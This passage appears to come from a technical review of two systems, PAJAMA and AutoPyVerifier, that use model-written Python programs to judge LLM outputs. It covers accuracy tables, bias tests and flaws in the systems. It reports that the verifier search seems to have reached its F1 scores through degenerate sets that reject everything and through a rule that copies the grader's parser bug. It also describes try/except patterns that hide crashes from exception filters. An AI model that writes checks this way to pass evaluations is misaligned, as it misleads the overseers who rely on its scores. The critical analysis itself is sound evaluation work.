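In the paper, Huang and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the programs in their main experiments, but on their project page they report the same 78.11% average for programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it is uncertain which model wrote the programs.

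The ten criteria in the prompt also matter. Without them, the writer model repeated itself so much that only six to eight programs per dataset remained after filtering and selection. Accuracy fell from 81.1% to 66.6% on JudgeLM and by 0.1 to 6.7 points on three other datasets. It rose by 1.1 points on PandaLM, which is within the margin of error for 894 test pairs.

### Moving programs to another dataset

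Programs written for one dataset also worked on the others. Across the 20 pairs of source and target datasets, accuracy was on average 1.6 points lower than with programs written for the target dataset, and for 15 pairs the difference was no more than two points. The programs written for Preference-700K did worst on other datasets, where accuracy was 3.7 points lower on average and 6.9 points lower on JudgeLM.

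Huang and colleagues transferred only the pool of candidate programs between datasets. For each transfer, they set the margins again and repeated the selection with labels from the target dataset, so these results do not show that a finished committee can judge new data without labels. The pools were also similar from the start, because the prompts for all five datasets used the same ten criteria and differed mainly in their ten examples. The experiment still suggests that a team can write one library of programs and pay only for new labels when the task changes.

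### Sending uncertain pairs to an LLM judge

PAJAMA can identify uncertain pairs by a probability near 50% from the label model or by strong disagreement among the votes. Both methods worked better than sending the judge a random selection or the pairs with the longest queries or responses. The table shows the average accuracy when PAJAMA sends different shares of the pairs to the judge. The programs alone score 78.1%.

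| LLM judge | 32% of pairs sent | 42% of pairs sent | All pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 80.0% | 79.7% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.2% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 82.0% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.8% | 84.8% | 87.7% |

With the three weaker judges, combining the judge and the programs gives higher accuracy than using either alone. This happens when the judge is more accurate than the programs on the uncertain pairs and less accurate on the rest. Qwen2.5-14B is so much more accurate overall that leaving any pairs to the programs lowers accuracy, so the programs only save time. When 42% of the pairs go to this judge, the system handles 20 pairs a second instead of 8.7. The best shares of pairs to send to the judges were chosen from the test results, so a pipeline would have to choose its own share on validation data, but accuracy changes little near the best share.

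The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, ModernBERT, as a router to predict which pairs the programs would get wrong. With 2,170 labelled pairs, it barely beat random selection. It needed 78,930 to match the signals that PAJAMA already gets from its votes, and it did not clearly beat them.

### Bias tests

To test for bias, Huang and colleagues took pairs of equally good responses and either swapped their order or altered one response without improving it, by adding formatting, fake citations, gendered wording or padding. The table gives the flip rate, the percentage of verdicts that changed, for a committee of eight programs from Prometheus and for three of the nine LLM judges.

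| | Order | Formatting | Citations | Gender | Padding | Mean of all five | Mean without order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAJAMA | 0 | 23.1 | 20.3 | 7.7 | 9.3 | 12.1 | 15.1 |
| PAJAMA after edits | 0 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 7.6 | 9.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.1 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 13.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.5 | 19.9 | 13.1 | 1.0 | 11.2 | 18.3 | 11.3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 93.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 20.1 | 1.8 |

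PAJAMA has the lowest mean flip rate of all the judges, but only because the order of the responses cannot affect its scores. On the other four tests, six of the nine LLM judges had a lower mean than PAJAMA, and none changed as many verdicts because of formatting as PAJAMA did. A low flip rate on those tests is not always a good sign, because a judge may be choosing by position. OLMo-2-13B changed 93.5% of its verdicts when the order changed, so it nearly always chose the response in the same position, and altering the text could hardly affect its choice.

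The programs' sensitivity to formatting and citations probably comes from their criteria. One criterion rewards numbered lists, bullet points and headers, and another treats citations, names, dates and numbers as signs of factual accuracy. The 2025 programs gave no extra weight to citations, and their committee preferred the response with fake citations in only 2.8% of pairs, compared with 47.1% for the 2026 committee. The two responses are otherwise equally good, so 47.1% is close to indifference, whereas an ideal judge would mark down invented sources.

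Because the bias is in the code, a developer can remove it by editing the programs. The researchers had a coding agent, Claude Code, do this, for example by deleting bonuses for lists and headers. The mean flip rate fell from 12.1% to 7.6%. However, the agent's instructions listed the four alterations used in the test, so the result may not extend to other biases. The more heavily formatted response also won slightly more often after the edits (53.3% of pairs, up from 48.9%). The paper does not report whether the edited programs judge ordinary pairs as accurately as before.

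### Errors that the whole committee shares

Although the programs cover ten criteria, most of them measure surface features of a text, such as word overlap with the query, sentence length, hedging words, lists and numbers. Suppose one response gives the wrong year for an event, with a citation and a tidy list, and the other gives the right year in a plain sentence. The programs for evidence, factual accuracy and structure may all score the first response higher. When they agree, the label model assigns high confidence to that choice, so PAJAMA does not send the pair to an LLM judge.

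The experiment on committee size shows how much the programs' errors overlap. Huang and colleagues drew programs at random, without selecting them by accuracy. The last column shows how accurate a majority vote would be if each program were right 62.1% of the time and all errors were independent:

| Programs | Measured accuracy | With independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 67.8% | 67.8% |
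| 5 | 68.5% | 71.8% |
| 20 | 71.1% | 86% |
| 50 | 71.4% | 96% |

The calculation is rough because accuracy varies between programs and datasets, but that variation can't explain the whole gap. Beyond 20 programs, adding votes made the result more stable between draws but barely more accurate. Most of the remaining errors are shared by many programs.

LLM judges have the same problem. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with PAJAMA, combined the verdicts of up to 20 LLM judges on six datasets. A label model that assumes independent errors beat a majority vote on three datasets and lost on the other three. On two datasets about helpful and safe answers, its accuracy was 57%, compared with 70% for the majority vote. Ratner and colleagues' example describes this kind of failure, in which voters that share errors look reliable because they agree.

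CARE addresses this by assuming that several hidden factors influence the scores, one of them quality and the others shared biases such as a preference for long answers. In one test, Zhao and colleagues added a dummy program that scored responses by length to a group of LLM judges and human raters. CARE assigned that program almost entirely to a separate factor, along with one small LLM judge that apparently also favoured length. In another test, they started with ten LLM judges and added programs one at a time from a set of 30 written by GPT-4o, using a labelled validation set to choose them. CARE did best with eight of the programs, and its average error was 15.2% lower than that of a majority vote.

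The votes alone are not enough to identify which hidden factor is quality. By default, one version of CARE picks the factor that explains the most shared variation. This would be the wrong factor if length affected every judge's votes more than substance did. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of human ratings.

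## AutoPyVerifier: verifiers searched on one model's outputs and tried on another's

PAJAMA uses labels to choose among finished programs, so it can drop a program with a small bug but cannot fix it. AutoPyVerifier, which Megagon Labs released in April 2026, also uses labels for repair. It gives a language model examples that a set of checks misjudged and asks for better code. *AutoPyVerifier* also tests the finished checks, unchanged, on outputs from a different model. This tests more directly whether finished functions generalise, because Huang and colleagues reselected PAJAMA's programs with new labels for each dataset.

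### How the search edits a set of checks

The search needs a list of queries paired with outputs that are labelled good or bad. In the experiments, GPT-4.1 wrote the outputs and each benchmark's own grader labelled them. The benchmarks were AIME (60 competition mathematics problems), LiveCodeBench (182 programming problems), ComplexFuncBench (240 requests, such as travel bookings, that require several calls to external functions) and IFBench (300 requests with checkable constraints).

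1. The writer model reads a description of the task and some labelled examples, and proposes up to three sets of Python checks. Each check returns `True` or `False`, and a set normally accepts an output only if every check returns `True`.
2. The system runs each new set on all the outputs and selects the set with the highest search score.
3. The model receives the selected set's code, with ten randomly chosen bad outputs that it accepted and ten good ones that it rejected. It describes the loopholes, the rules that are too strict and the edits it would make.
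4. The model then receives the code, this diagnosis and the same examples, and writes up to three revised sets. The process returns to step 2.
5. After 20 rounds, the system returns the set with the highest F1, preferring the smaller set when scores are close.

Many of the checks depend on another model call. The code lists the fields it needs, such as the final answer, and a language model extracts them from the query and the output. This extraction may not be deterministic, even though the Python is, and it costs money for every output. It can also introduce errors, as it did in NSVIF, where GPT-4.1 sometimes altered the response before it reached the checker.

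### The search score

The score that decides which set to edit next is

F1 + α √(ln(1 + T) / (1 + t)) − β |V| + γ R

F1 is the measure used for NSVIF. If TP is the number of good outputs accepted, FP the number of bad outputs accepted and FN the number of good outputs rejected,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The next term raises the score of sets the search has rarely selected. T counts all selections so far, and t counts how often the search has selected this set. After ten selections, the square root is 1.55 for a set never selected and 0.77 for one selected three times. |V| is the number of checks, so the formula penalizes larger sets. R is 1 if the set accepts more than half of the good outputs and rejects more than half of the bad ones, and 0 otherwise, so a set that accepts or rejects everything gets no bonus.

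The size of the bonus can change which set the search edits next, but not the final choice, which depends on F1. Suppose 60% of outputs are good. Set A has one check and accepts everything, which gives an F1 of 0.75. Set B has two checks, accepts 70% of the good outputs and rejects 65% of the bad ones, which gives an F1 of 0.72. If neither set has been edited and β is 0.1, A leads by 0.65 to 0.62 when γ is 0.1, but B leads by 1.02 to 0.65 when γ is 0.5. The system would return A in both cases, although B classifies 68% of outputs correctly and A only 60%.

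The published code may calculate the bonus differently. The package page for *AutoPyVerifier* describes thresholds for "acceptance precision" and "rejection precision", which presumably mean the share of accepted outputs that are good and the share of rejected outputs that are bad.

### Scores on the outputs that guided the search

Five writer models each ran the whole search on each benchmark. The table shows F1, in percent, for the initial and final sets:

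| Writer model | AIME | LiveCodeBench | ComplexFuncBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8 → 80.1 | 47.4 → 79.6 | 30.1 → 85.1 | 28.5 → 42.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.6 → 73.8 | 43.7 → 56.8 | 27.7 → 62.4 | 25.7 → 39.5 |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 46.7 → 62.5 | 38.6 → 64.0 | 55.6 → 96.4 | 29.4 → 81.5 |
| Gemini-3.1 Flash | 38.8 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 49.9 | 47.9 → 84.9 | 41.1 → 51.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.8 → 73.1 | 37.8 → 37.8 | 27.7 → 54.0 | 39.5 → 59.1 |

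The largest gain, 55.0 points, is for GPT-5.4 on ComplexFuncBench. The final sets contain between one and six checks.

These scores come from the same labelled outputs that guided the search. The paper describes no split into training and test outputs, and the package takes a single labelled file. On AIME, the search could show the writer model up to 400 examples of errors, drawn from 60 outputs. The researchers also tried 27 combinations of α, β and γ and reported the best. One run can produce 63 sets, so each final score may be the best of about 1,700. Even if the writer model had never seen the outputs, the bound used for PAJAMA would allow measured accuracies on AIME to be off by 30 points. The table shows that the edits fitted the labelled outputs, but not that they would help on other outputs.

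### The same checks on another model's outputs

For the second test, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered the same questions, the benchmarks' graders labelled its outputs, and the researchers ran the same initial and final sets on them:

| Writer model | AIME | LiveCodeBench | ComplexFuncBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.1 → 74.8 | 43.9 → 78.7 | 49.7 → 49.7 | 25.1 → 37.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.1 → 73.3 | 47.7 → 53.9 | 49.7 → 46.1 | 22.4 → 41.5 |
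| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 66.1 → 77.3 | 41.2 → 58.8 | 23.7 → 74.3 | 25.1 → 79.5 |
| Gemini-3.1 Flash | 41.2 → 91.6 | 41.2 → 58.8 | 49.7 → 55.3 | 33.5 → 41.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.1 → 53.3 | 41.2 → 41.2 | 49.7 → 49.7 | 41.5 → 63.1 |

On AIME, LiveCodeBench and IFBench, the edits raised F1 by an average of 21.0 points in the first test and 20.1 in the second, so nearly all of the improvement carried over. Gemini-3.1 Pro's checks for IFBench scored 79.5, only two points below their score on the original outputs. These results are much better than those in ExecJudges, where corrections based on labelled errors hardly helped on new passages. One likely reason is that AutoPyVerifier's initial sets were poor enough to have obvious mistakes to fix.

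ComplexFuncBench is the exception. Its average gain fell from 38.8 points to 10.5, and almost all of the remaining gain came from Gemini-3.1 Pro. The score for GPT-5.4's checks fell from 85.1 to 49.7, the same as for its initial set.

The questions did not change, so the test covers new responses but not new prompts. A check that encoded something specific to a particular question would keep that advantage.

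### Sets that seem to reject everything

Several scores in the first table repeat exactly. Three writer models start at 38.8 on AIME, two at 37.8 on LiveCodeBench and two at 27.7 on ComplexFuncBench. Different programs would rarely get identical scores unless they returned identical verdicts, and the simplest way to do that is to return the same verdict for every output.

A set that accepts everything is the obvious candidate. If a share p of the outputs is good, then TP is p, FP is 1 − p and FN is zero, so

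F1 = 2p / (2p + 1 − p) = 2p / (1 + p)

F1 favours lenient checks. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by accepting everything. They also show that a classifier with accurate probabilities maximises F1 by accepting anything whose chance of being good is at least half the best achievable F1. If that best F1 is 60%, an output with a 30% chance of being good is accepted.

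But the repeated scores do not fit this formula. The paper gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on each benchmark, which should equal p. Sets that accept everything would then score between 51.5 and 76.3 by the formula, well above the repeated scores.

Another version of F1 fits much better. Scikit-learn's *f1_score*, a standard Python function, has a documented "macro" option that calculates F1 once with "good" as the target and once with "bad", then averages the two. A set that rejects everything scores zero with "good" as the target and 2(1 − p)/(2 − p) with "bad", so its average is (1 − p)/(2 − p). A set that accepts everything averages p/(1 + p).

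| | AIME | LiveCodeBench | ComplexFuncBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs (p) | 36.7% | 39.0% | 61.7% | 34.7% |
| Accept everything, ordinary F1 | 53.7 | 56.1 | 76.3 | 51.5 |
| Accept everything, averaged F1 | 26.8 | 28.1 | 38.1 | 25.7 |
| Reject everything, averaged F1 | 38.8 | 37.9 | 27.7 | 39.5 |
| Repeated score | 38.8 | 37.8 | 27.7 | 39.5 |

The last two rows differ only by 0.1 on LiveCodeBench. On IFBench, Claude Haiku 4.5's initial set and GPT-5.4 mini's final set have the same score. They also tie in the second test, at 41.5, which is what both would score if they rejected everything and 29% of the new outputs were good. If 29% were good, a set that accepted everything would score 22.5, close to the 22.4 that GPT-5.4 mini's initial set scored.

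This is still an inference, because the paper gives the metric only as "F1" and does not report how many outputs each set accepted. AIME also fits the inference less well than the other benchmarks do. The three sets that tied at 38.8 scored 50.1, 41.2 and 34.1 on the second model's answers, so they can't all reject every answer they receive. They may have rejected all of GPT-4.1's answers for a reason that did not apply to the other model's.

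If the inference is right, GPT-5.4 mini's gain of 13.8 points on IFBench came from replacing a set that accepts everything with one that rejects everything. The search gives neither set a bonus, but the final choice ignores the bonus. It would also mean that Claude Haiku 4.5 never found anything better for LiveCodeBench than rejecting every program. This may be because the code it wrote failed to run and the system counted each failure as a rejection, as SPADE does. The paper doesn't report crash counts, which could have confirmed or ruled this out.

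GPT-5.4's apparent failure on ComplexFuncBench also looks different when its score is converted into counts. Its 49.7 is what a set of checks scores by rejecting all 240 outputs if exactly three of them are good. GPT-5.4's checks would then have been right on 237 outputs, or 98.8%, while missing all three good ones. With so few good outputs, the benchmark can hardly measure transfer. Gemini-3.1 Pro's 74.3 is about what a set scores by accepting the three good outputs and six bad ones, and missing one of the three would lower that to 67.

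### What the successful checks look for

The appendix lists the best set for each benchmark. Gemini-3.1 Pro's set for IFBench puts 32 rules into a single function, which the size penalty counts as one check. Most of the rules match the benchmark's own phrasing. One applies to "write exactly 3 paragraphs" but not to "write exactly three paragraphs", because it looks for digits. Such rules can check any model's answer to an instruction worded like the benchmark's, which may explain the good result in the second test. But they would miss many instructions from ordinary users.

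Another rule, for lists with sub-bullets, rejects a response if bold text follows an asterisk used as a bullet mark. According to a comment in the code, the grader's parser fails on such bullets, though a person would see nothing wrong with them. The labels come from that grader, so the search raised F1 by copying the grader's bug into the rule.

Gemini-3.1 Pro's checks for ComplexFuncBench look for successful calls to the functions that a request seems to need, and identify a failed call by its error message. That message comes from the outside function, not from the model that called it, which may have helped the checks transfer to another model's outputs. But the code determines which functions a request needs by searching the request for strings. When a taxi search function is available, the code requires a call to it for any request containing "cab", including a request for a business-class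 cabin.

GPT-5.4's best set for AIME accepts an answer only if it equals a "reference answer". Competition problems and responses to them don't normally include one, so the language model that extracts the fields must have solved the problem itself or received the answer from another source. Either way, the correct answer is determined outside the Python code, which only compares two values.

The researchers also gave the best checks to GPT-4.1 as tools and told it to call at least one before answering. Its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench. On the other three benchmarks it rose by 1.6 to 6.6 points, or between four and seven more correct answers on each. The search had used the labels for these same questions, so the gains may be smaller on new ones. The researchers also didn't test GPT-4.1 with useless tools, which would have shown how much it gained from simply reviewing its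 draft.

### Published code that hides its own errors

Several of the printed checks for ComplexFuncBench begin by reading a conversation log in JSON, a structured text format. Shortened and with different names, the pattern is:

```python
def ends_with_answer(query, response):
    try:
        log = json.loads(response)
    except Exception:
        log = []
    if not log:
        return False
    last = log[-1]
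    ...
```

If the response is not valid JSON, the code treats the error as a "no", as function `b` did in the bullet-point example. A good conversation stored as plain text therefore gets the same verdict as a failed one. The original code first looks for a log supplied by the extraction model, but if that model returns nothing, it follows the same steps.

This function would almost never raise an error, even on a million plain-text responses. A response containing only the number 42 would crash it, because 42 is valid JSON and the code then tries to take the last element of a number, but few samples contain such a response. If a fifth of the held-out responses are plain text and the rest are JSON, the function can also pass the variation check, even though it rejects every good plain-text response.

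A writer model can protect any function completely by putting its whole body inside such a `try` block. Suppose the original function has verdict accuracy a and crashes on a share c of responses, and a share b of those responses are bad. Returning `False` after every exception changes the accuracy to

a + cb

and adds false failures on a share c(1 − b) of all responses. For example, if a function crashes on 10% of responses and 30% of those are bad, its accuracy rises by three points, but it now silently rejects good responses that make up 7% of the total. Its measured crash rate falls from 10% to zero, apart from any timeouts, so it passes every filter that looks only for exceptions.

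Other printed checks fail in the opposite direction. The initial AIME set has a check that returns `True` when it can't read the final number, and a LiveCodeBench check returns `True` when it has no test results. When a set requires every check to pass, returning `True` leaves the result to the other checks, while a single `False` rejects the response. AutoPyVerifier's prompt allows only these two values, so a check has no separate value for cases it can't judge. If the prompt instead told the writer model to make checks return `None` in such cases, the filter could count those results as unusable outputs.
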